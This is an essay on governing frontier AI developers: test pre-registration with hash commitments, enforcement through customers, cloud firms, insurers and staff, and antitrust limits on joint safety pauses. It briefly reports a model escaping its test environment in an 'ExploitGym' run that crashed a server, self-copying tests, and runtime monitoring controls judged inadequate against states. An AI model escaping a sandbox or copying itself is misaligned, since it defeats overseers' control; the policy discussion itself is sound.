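Anyone could check a genome laboratory's claim to have released its sequence by looking in a public database. Each laboratory had also reserved part of the genome and reported its output, so funders knew roughly how much sequence to expect and could tell that any missing from the database was late.

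Outsiders cannot tell whether an AI company has withheld a test result, because they do not know how many tests it ran. Testing the model after its release may not reveal what was withheld, because the public version has safeguards that the tested version may have lacked. A company could therefore break a promise to "publish test results" without anyone noticing, which almost never happened with a promise to publish human DNA.

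Selective reporting can also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a test is noisy enough that a dangerous model has a 30 per cent chance of passing it. If the company runs five independent versions and reports only the best result, the chance that it has a pass to report is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent

Everything in the company's report could be true, but readers would also need to know about the other four tests, which the company has no reason to mention.

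### Registering tests in advance

Medical editors dealt with much the same problem by making companies register trials before enrolling patients. AI developers could register in advance any test on which they intend to base a decision about releasing or using a model. They run far too many small automatic checks during training to register them all.

Each entry would give the model, the danger being tested for, the test's set-up, the result that would count as a failure, and a finishing date. The register should reject incomplete entries, since drug companies often left the most important field blank when they could. The developer would have to file the result, or explain why there wasn't one, within, say, 30 days of the finishing date. Results about weapons could go only to vetted experts, but the public would still see that the test had taken place and that somebody had received the result.

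Developers would object that the register told rivals about models they had not announced. They could solve this with a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short code. The developer writes its entry, adds a long random number, and publishes only the code:

code = hash(entry + random number)

In practice nobody can work backwards from the code to the entry, and the random number prevents rivals from guessing likely entries and checking whether they match. When the developer later reveals the entry and the number, anyone can run the formula again. If the developer has changed even one digit of its failure threshold, the codes will differ. The developer would eventually have to reveal every entry, because otherwise it could register a strict version and a lenient one and reveal only the one its model had passed.

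A company could still cheat by running a test in secret and registering it only once it knew the model would pass. Outsiders could not detect this from the register. But large tests use a lot of computing power and leave records, so an auditor inside the company could compare those records with the register. An employee who knew about an unregistered test could also report a definite breach, which is seldom possible when a company has only promised to test "appropriately".

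Developers could also report on the results form whether the model stayed inside the test environment. In the ExploitGym run that crashed Artifactory on 4 July, it did not. If a model gets out, a consortium could forbid its developer to start the next run until the developer has explained why.

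## Who could make AI companies keep a consortium's rules?

A consortium could forbid a developer from repeating a test that a model had escaped from, but a developer that ignored the ban would lose little more than its membership. Scientists obeyed funders and journals because they needed grants and publications. AI companies depend on customers, funders, skilled staff and suppliers of computing power, so these groups could in principle enforce a consortium's rules in the same way.

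### Governments and businesses as customers

A government can refuse to buy from companies that break a consortium's rules, often without passing a law. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A similar order could require a certificate from an auditor approved by the consortium.

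But a government can also use its purchasing power to weaken a company's safety rules. In February 2026 Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Government contracts are also modest compared with the leading developers' revenue, which is now tens of billions of dollars a year. The Pentagon contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won in July 2025 were worth up to $200 million each.

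Large businesses matter more to the developers' sales. Many already require software suppliers to pass a security audit, and they could ask for a safety audit too. They also have some influence even when they make no demands. Trout points out that models' use in core banking work has been slowed because they make things up, which gives developers a strong commercial reason to fix the problem.

Business customers mostly care about failures that hurt them. A bank will drop a chatbot that invents account terms, but it loses nothing if the same model helps a stranger make a virus. So business customers could probably enforce rules about reliability much better than rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

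### Cloud and chip suppliers

Developers need huge numbers of chips, which they buy from a few manufacturers or rent from cloud companies. A cloud company knows who its biggest customers are and can cut them off. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals to make cloud companies check customers' identities, keep records and help enforce safety rules, much as banks help stop money laundering.

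Cloud companies sometimes act on how customers behave. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft acted because of a newspaper investigation, which suggests that a cloud company may not know what a customer is doing even when it can stop it.

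Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor or control models while people are using them. For fifteen of these, a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. None would be adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. People can also run smaller open-weight models on their own computers, where no cloud company can monitor them.

Cloud providers would also have conflicts of interest if a consortium relied on them to enforce its rules. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and also build their own models. Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. If one of them cut off a developer for breaking a rule, it would be punishing either a rival, which might sue, or a company it partly owns.

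### Could insurers police the developers?

Trout makes the most detailed case for a gatekeeper, and proposes insurers for the role. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company that might cause it, and can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. If the law also requires developers to be insured, a refusal is as serious as losing a licence, and the insurer becomes "the centralized body for industry self-regulation".

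Trout thinks this would work well only if the law met several conditions:

- It should apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophes, such as a biological attack or the failure of critical infrastructure.
- Each developer should have to carry about $2 billion of cover or more, without the exclusions insurers usually write for such events.
- Developers should not be able to use a "captive", an insurer that a company owns and that covers only that company.
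- The insurer should have a high rating for financial strength.

Without the ban on captives, Google or Microsoft would insure itself through a subsidiary, and nobody independent would inspect it. The high limit matters because an insurer that risks only $100 million on each of many customers can set a rough price and learn from the claims, but a $2 billion loss is too large for it to learn that way.

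Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell so much cover. After talking to some of them, Trout expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. The developers would then need to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, and each member would want the others to be careful because it would share their losses. If the developers could not agree to form one, the government could force insurance companies to cover them jointly, at a higher price.

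The history of nuclear power supports this only in part. Before the Three Mile Island accident, reactor operators already had liability insurance from an investor-owned insurer, and since 1975 the Price-Anderson Act had made them share the cost of any very large accident. But they began to police each other effectively only after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying premiums in advance to a mutual insurer. The premiums may have helped, but the accident itself explains the change at least as well.

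Higher premiums alone might not change a developer's behaviour either, so insurers would have to rely mostly on the threat to refuse cover. Trout estimates that insurers might charge 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year. If a failed inspection raised the premium by a quarter, the developer would pay an extra $50 million, half of what the invented company in the earlier example lost by delaying a launch for a month.

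Critics doubt that insurers can price the risk of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past ones and cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Trout replies that insurers can require precautions even when they can't calculate a fair price, as cyber insurers do with two-factor authentication. They could also require companies to follow a consortium's testing rules.

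A negligence rule could undermine the scheme. Under such a rule, a company pays only if it took less than reasonable care, and courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. An insurer that covered the whole industry could therefore save money by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to keep the reasonable-care rule, so his plans for AI law would not fit well with this scheme.

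Some insurers, including Munich Re and several start-ups, already cover small and medium-sized AI failures. Trout does not expect them to offer meaningful cover for catastrophes unless the law requires it. Trout has a commercial interest in such a law, but the argument about incentives is sound. For a voluntary consortium, the main weakness of this approach is that Congress would have to act first.

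### Investors, exchanges and journals

Investors could refuse to fund a developer that broke the rules. A stock exchange could make compliance a condition of listing, as American exchanges already require companies to have an audit committee. Selling shares to the public also makes a company more legally accountable for its promises, because shareholders may be able to sue for fraud if it falsely tells them that it follows a consortium's rules.

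For now, investors mostly seem to push AI companies to move fast. Trout notes that a start-up that grows more slowly than it promised may lose its backers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' cash "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". If a disaster ruined a company, its shareholders would lose no more than their shares were worth, however much the disaster harmed everyone else. Investors will soon have more information about at least one developer, because Anthropic is preparing to list its shares.

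Conferences and journals have the least leverage over AI companies, because customers can judge a model by trying it. Doctors can't judge a new drug that way, so drug companies need leading journals. A conference can still influence individual researchers, who want publications for their careers. NeurIPS already makes authors complete a checklist on how others could reproduce their work and how it might affect society.

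### Employees

AI companies compete hard for a small number of skilled researchers, who know far more than any auditor about what happens inside them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company. He called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls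 and that it slowed down when necessary.

Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, credits Coxon's resignation with starting the new push for AI reform. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, suggested that it was "orchestrated". Within days, Amodei published a first call to slow down.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by late November, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Amodei has confirmed that Anthropic pushed back its releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These delays are a real sacrifice, but it is unclear how much staff pressure contributed to them.

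Recruits can also influence AI companies' safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this approach but worries that some candidates praise the practice just to get hired. He also thinks Anthropic's own standards are far too low, in which case rivals that copied them would still not be safe.

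Employees have so far used their power cautiously. The July letter was a request to the government and did not commit anyone to stop work if a company broke a rule. Many employees own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind, and those who resign lose their influence inside the company. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio in October 2026, urges them to resign anyway. But if the most worried employees do, fewer people will remain who would object to a skipped test or report it. A consortium could make better use of employees by giving them a confidential way to report breaches and forbidding members to punish them for it.

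### Meta, Nvidia and the open-weight developers

Meta and Nvidia have been willing to make promises but not to accept a body with power over them. Mark Zuckerberg drafted the White House accord, but he had reportedly advised Trump against the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang also opposed new rules. The two companies' interests differ, since Meta would have to take tests designed by its competitors, while Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and might sell fewer if developers slowed down.

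Some of the opposition is reasonable. Li Jia reports a fear that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become a barrier to entry and leave open-weight developers with little say in standards they might later have to meet.

Open-weight developers are not far behind. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months.

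If the leading companies follow a rule to put strong safeguards on any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody else does, the rule would delay the danger more than prevent it. On these estimates, anyone might be able to download a comparable model and remove its safeguards within three to seven months. Governments and companies could use the delay to fix software or tighten the screening of DNA orders, but only if the developers had told them what to expect. Disclosure rules would therefore remain useful even if many companies stayed outside the consortium.

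Rules that slow the leaders down are harder to sustain. In the worst case, a rule delays the leaders by 90 days and their followers not at all, which erases a three-month lead. The leaders' true lead is longer than public scores suggest, because they have stronger models they have not released. A late release also slows some followers, who train on the leaders' outputs. But a company that expects to lose its lead will be tempted to leave the consortium, even if it agrees with the rule.

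Cloud companies could do a little to enforce a consortium's rules on open-weight models. Ansari notes that retraining can remove the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform that runs it can survive. Someone running thousands of copies of a large model would probably need to rent chips from a cloud company, though a small group running one copy might not.

### Chinese companies

Chinese developers would be outside an American consortium, but they are subject to other rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a national standard from April 2025 that covers 31 kinds of risk, from illegal content to unreliable service. The standard and the assessments that public chatbots must pass before launch deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

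Chinese companies have begun to pay more attention to the larger dangers. In July 2025 an updated set of voluntary commitments added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" that would trigger extra precautions and "red lines" that could stop a release. DeepSeek reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or hack, but did not publish the results.

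An American consortium could do little to punish these companies, but it could publish tests that they might choose to use and exchange warnings with them. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require both tests for catastrophic risks and safety frameworks like those of Western developers. If the regulators agreed, companies in both countries could follow similar rules, with different authorities enforcing them. As a first step between the two governments, the United States has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei.

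### The law Amodei wants, and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. VandeHei and Allen report that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that the government could block training or a release. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

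States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for carelessness. In June, Anthropic proposed fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 1 per cent fine would be $200 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

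Anthropic has started to follow some of the plan on its own, and outside evaluators now work inside the company. But Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," Sacks wrote, but makers of small custom models could not absorb them. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small company's sales. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.1 per cent of its sales on them, while a start-up with $50 million in sales would spend 40 per cent.

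How serious this is depends on who has to comply. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and said Anthropic had written it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. That is plausible, because computing gets cheaper and more companies cross a fixed threshold each year. The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Ansari explains that a developer can train a model with less computing power and compensate by letting it work longer on each problem.

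Hassabis proposed a threshold based on test scores, which would address much of Sacks's objection and still cover a small company that had built something dangerous. It would not remove the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules it already follows, but such rules can still be good.

Other companies have also asked for limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to prove that their safeguards work before moving to a higher capability level. Even so, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

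### A British plan for an international compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always control AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day.

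The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better forum than most for dealing with holdouts. But a text that both governments could accept would probably be vague. Burnham has also indicated that he wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, so companies could endorse the principles well before anyone could penalise them for ignoring them. The compact would help a consortium more if governments agreed on something narrow, such as which incidents developers must report to authorities in each other's countries.

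### Does the threat of law help a voluntary body?

The threat of regulation can give companies a reason to cooperate. Trout cites research suggesting that the nuclear industry's self-regulation lasted partly because the government could have imposed stricter rules at any time. American AI companies have had less reason to fear regulation. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that in September House Speaker Mike Johnson said making AI safe was the companies' responsibility, and that Sacks told Amodei the leading developers did not need anyone's permission to slow down.

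The threat has grown since the Democrats won Congress, but it is still uncertain. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly see AI leaders as a political liability. Politicians may find it easier to regulate an unpopular industry, but they may also be less willing to pass a law that its executives recommend.

A voluntary body can also weaken the case for a law. Johnson could point to the White House accord as evidence that the companies were already dealing with the problem. If Congress waited to see whether the accord worked, the companies would gain time whether or not they kept their promises. Setting a date to review the accord, with a bill ready in case it had failed, would make this tactic less attractive.

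A consortium would be needed even if Congress passed a law. Congress can require an independent test, but it cannot rewrite the test every few months as models improve. Company engineers and outside evaluators would still have to work out most of the details. Nuclear operators likewise kept their own inspectors after the government tightened its rules.

The European Union already backs a voluntary code of practice with a law, the AI Act. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company that does not sign the code has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act to offer its models in Europe.

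## Would a safety consortium restrain its founders or protect them?

Meta could refuse to sign the European code because it had another way to comply with the law. A developer that disliked a private consortium's rules might have no alternative if its customers insisted on them. If the largest companies wrote those rules, they could use safety to keep competitors out.

### How safety rules could shut out competitors

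One argument is that a safety consortium would protect its founders from competition, because they would write its rules. Complying would have fixed costs, such as audit fees, which weigh most heavily on small companies. Small companies and open-weight developers would then fall behind or give up.

In the earlier example, testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, which is 0.1 per cent of sales for a company with $20 billion in sales but 40 per cent for a start-up with $50 million. If the start-up closed and its customers moved to the large company, the large company would gain up to $50 million in annual sales, two and a half times its compliance costs. It could therefore profit from the rule even if the tests made nobody safer.

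Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. He made a similar argument in September 2026, just after Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slowdown with rivals. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes him as saying that companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption are seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. But the Trump administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

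The first premise is true of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose rules three leading developers are drafting. The premise about fixed costs is only partly true. A model that cannot write working code does not need a month of hacking tests, so a small developer's audit may be cheaper. The costs of legal advice and secure computer systems vary less between developers.

The conclusion follows only if outsiders have to comply. A start-up can ignore a consortium that has no power over anyone, but not one whose certificate its customers or insurers demand. This is a problem for anyone designing a consortium, because the customers and insurers who could make the founders obey the rules could also turn the rules into a barrier for everyone else.

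Some rules, such as a 90-day wait that applied only to the most capable models, would hurt the founders most. Founders who accept such a rule are harder to accuse of protecting themselves than founders who support only paperwork.

### Boiler parts and plastic pipes

Companies have used safety standards against competitors before. In the early 1970s McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, but a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, had begun to win customers. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler safety code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He and the committee's chairman helped write a letter asking ASME about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman then drafted ASME's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller used it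 to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable.

In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical safety code that many states and cities had written into law. Members of the association behind the code could vote at its annual meeting, so the steel companies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join and vote against plastic. They won by 394 votes to 390. One steel company argued that competition law did not apply to this kind of lobbying, but the Supreme Court disagreed in 1988.

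Two lawsuits cannot show how common such abuse is, or that the codes were shams. The boiler code had helped to make boiler explosions rare. A standards body can do a lot for safety and still let one company use it against another. Responsible Care is a better example of a body that protected its industry without restraining it much, since its members did not reduce their pollution any faster than other chemical companies.

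### Do the proposed safeguards work?

Demis Hassabis's capability threshold addresses part of the objection, because many small companies would pay nothing for audits. It would help the best open-weight developers less, because they are only months behind the leaders and would soon cross any threshold the leaders had crossed.

A rule based on capability can also favor some developers over others, even if its wording is neutral. For example, a rule might require every developer of a highly capable model to be able to withdraw it after release. Closed developers could comply easily, but open-weight developers never could. The rule has a real safety reason, but a fairer version would specify the danger, such as help with biological weapons, and accept any precaution the developer could show was effective, such as removing the relevant material from the training data.

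Hassabis would also give independent members a majority on the board. That would help if the founders could not choose or dismiss those members, and if the members had their own technical staff. Without that staff, they would have to rely on the founders to tell them whether a rule was necessary.

Open procedures make it harder for a few companies to settle a rule in private, but the steel companies won their vote because membership was open. A consortium could avoid this by giving developers, evaluators and customers each a fixed share of the votes, no matter how many people they bring.

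### Could a private body delay a law?

A second objection is that a consortium could delay legislation by making the problem look solved, as the White House accord may already have done. A permanent body with respected directors would be more convincing than a signed promise, so busy legislators would have more reason to turn to other issues.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the White House accord largely for this reason. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her calling big technology companies' self-regulation "a proven failure" and reports that she wants Congress to act. Stan notes that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

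Research on other industries is less discouraging. In 2000 the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled an industry that cleans up just enough to persuade people that campaigning for a law is not worth the trouble. No law follows, but under some conditions everyone is better off, because the public gets cleaner air without a political fight. The economists also found evidence in toxic emissions data that American companies cleaned up more when conservation groups had more members and the threat of regulation was greater.

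However, people in the model can see how much the industry has done before they decide whether to campaign. American factories had to report their emissions, whereas AI developers can keep most of their test results private. A consortium that published little could therefore reassure voters without making anyone much safer.

The record in AI is mixed. Developers' voluntary safety frameworks gave California something to write into law, so promises can also speed up legislation. The federal government had failed to create a regulator before the Standards Authority existed, so the Authority did not cause that failure. But Duball concluded after the accord that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework". If the new Congress takes up a bill in 2027, a clearer test will be whether the founders support it or cite the Authority as a reason to weaken it.

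### Why the law distrusts agreements between rivals

Competition (antitrust) law makes it harder for founders to use a consortium either to protect themselves or to restrain each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how the main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, would apply to AI developers.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. If one company delays a product, its customers can go to a rival, but they can't if all the rivals agree to delay. The companies can then charge more or improve their products less.

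Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a court first asks whether there was an agreement. A developer that decides alone to hold back a model is unlikely to violate Section 1, even if others do the same. If there was an agreement, courts normally treat deals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning they do not consider the companies' reasons. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

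Safety is a risky defence even under the rule of reason. A society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law assumes that competition is good for customers. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product, but a company's lawyers could not count on that.

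A shared test standard and a joint delay are therefore very different in law. Developers who agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability can each still launch whenever they like, and customers can compare the results. An agreement that nobody will launch until everyone has passed limits output. The table applies Felstead's analysis to the main kinds of safety agreement.

| Agreement | What each company still decides | Antitrust risk |
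|---|---|---|
| Common test methods and reports | Whether and when to launch | Low |
| Testing each other's models and sharing incident reports | Whether and when to launch | Low, unless the companies also exchange prices or launch plans |
| Separate contracts with one auditor, who can tell all of them to pause when one model fails | When to launch, until any member's model fails | Substantial |
| A contract to pause together when a model fails | When to launch, until any member's model fails | High |
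| A pause required by law | Nothing during the pause | Very low |

Felstead points out that a joint pause would work only if the companies made firm commitments, notified each other of failures, checked that everyone had stopped and penalised cheats, and that these same features would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Penalties are risky in themselves, because a company expelled by its rivals may accuse them of a boycott. FINRA, by contrast, can expel a broker because federal law gives it that power and a federal agency supervises it.

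A consortium could reduce the risk by publishing whether each model passed and leaving the developer to decide how to respond. Customers and insurers could then decide independently whether to accept a model that had failed. The developer would still have a strong reason to fix the model, but would not have promised its rivals anything about the launch date.

### What existing law protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some antitrust protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government and later lose a private antitrust lawsuit, they pay only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages.

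Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint work on testing methods. But the Act applies to people making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify. It also excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a member's products, and most exchanges of information about prices and sales. The Act would therefore offer little help to a joint pause.

Since 2004, the Act has covered standards bodies that have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. A club of three developers would have to change a good deal to qualify. Even then, the Act would protect only the club itself, not the companies that take part in it. Under broadly similar guidance, the European Commission normally considers a standard harmless if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, everyone can use it on fair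 terms and nobody has to follow it.

These limits are now being tested in court. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They claim the companies made a deal that would reduce the value of subscriptions, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

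Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. But that same week, an OpenAI executive said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That work may have had nothing to do with the pace of development, but the plaintiffs' lawyers will probably want to know what the companies discussed. A developer that now delays a model for its own reasons also has to worry that someone will cite the delay as proof of an agreement.

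### Felstead's remedies and the case against an exemption

To make safety agreements less risky, Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes that Congress amend the research act to allow limits on output that demonstrably reduce a danger. A specific event, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would have to trigger the limit, which would be temporary, public and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law.

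Other remedies need no new law. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the new guidelines to explicitly protect safety research. Developers can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which the department says how it would apply the law to a plan they describe. ProMarket recommends this procedure to stop a defensive AI coalition from becoming a front for a cartel.

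Most experts seem to prefer guidance to an antitrust exemption. This was the most common view among the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one of whom warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", though they propose a way to structure safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

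Congress has come closer to an exemption than this might suggest. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

Enforcers have not ruled out cooperation on safety. Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption, but he had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about the companies' plans before judging them. The EU antitrust chief's view that competition reduces risk is more convincing for unreliable products than for catastrophes, whose victims may not be customers.

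Guidance would be enough for common tests and incident reports, which are probably legal already. It would be a weak basis for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a specified threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Under such a law, the founders also would not decide when their competitors had to stop.

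### How an outsider could tell the difference

The consortium's fees would be better evidence of whether it restrains or protects its founders than its charter, because any such body would promise to put safety first. If it funded audits with a levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue, a company with revenue of $20 billion would pay $20 million and one with $50 million would pay $50,000. Founders who mainly wanted to burden small competitors would have no reason to agree to that.

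Companies should not be able to shop around for the most lenient auditor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market also protects careful auditors from competitors who cut corners.

The consortium should offer its certificate to non-members on the same terms as members. For each rule, it should publish the votes, the objections and an estimate of what compliance would cost a company that had no part in writing it. A developer that fails should be told why in writing, unlike Hydrolevel, which first heard of ASME's damaging letter from a former customer. The developer should also have a quick appeal to people the founders did not appoint.

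A higher failure rate among outsiders' models would not prove bias, because those models might be less safe. The body could check by giving a second team a sample of test records with the developers' names removed. If the second team passed many of the outsiders' models that the first team had failed, but agreed with it about the founders' models, that would suggest the first team was biased against outsiders.

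The consortium could avoid becoming an excuse for political inaction by reporting every year which rules its members had broken and which it could not enforce. Legislators could use the report to identify which rules needed to become law. A consortium that hid its failures, or lobbied against giving its own rules legal force, would deserve more suspicion.

The best evidence that a consortium restrains its founders would be a decision that cost one of them money. For example, the consortium might refuse to certify a founder's model shortly before launch and publish the reason. The founder might then spend two months fixing the problem while a smaller competitor was already selling a certified model.
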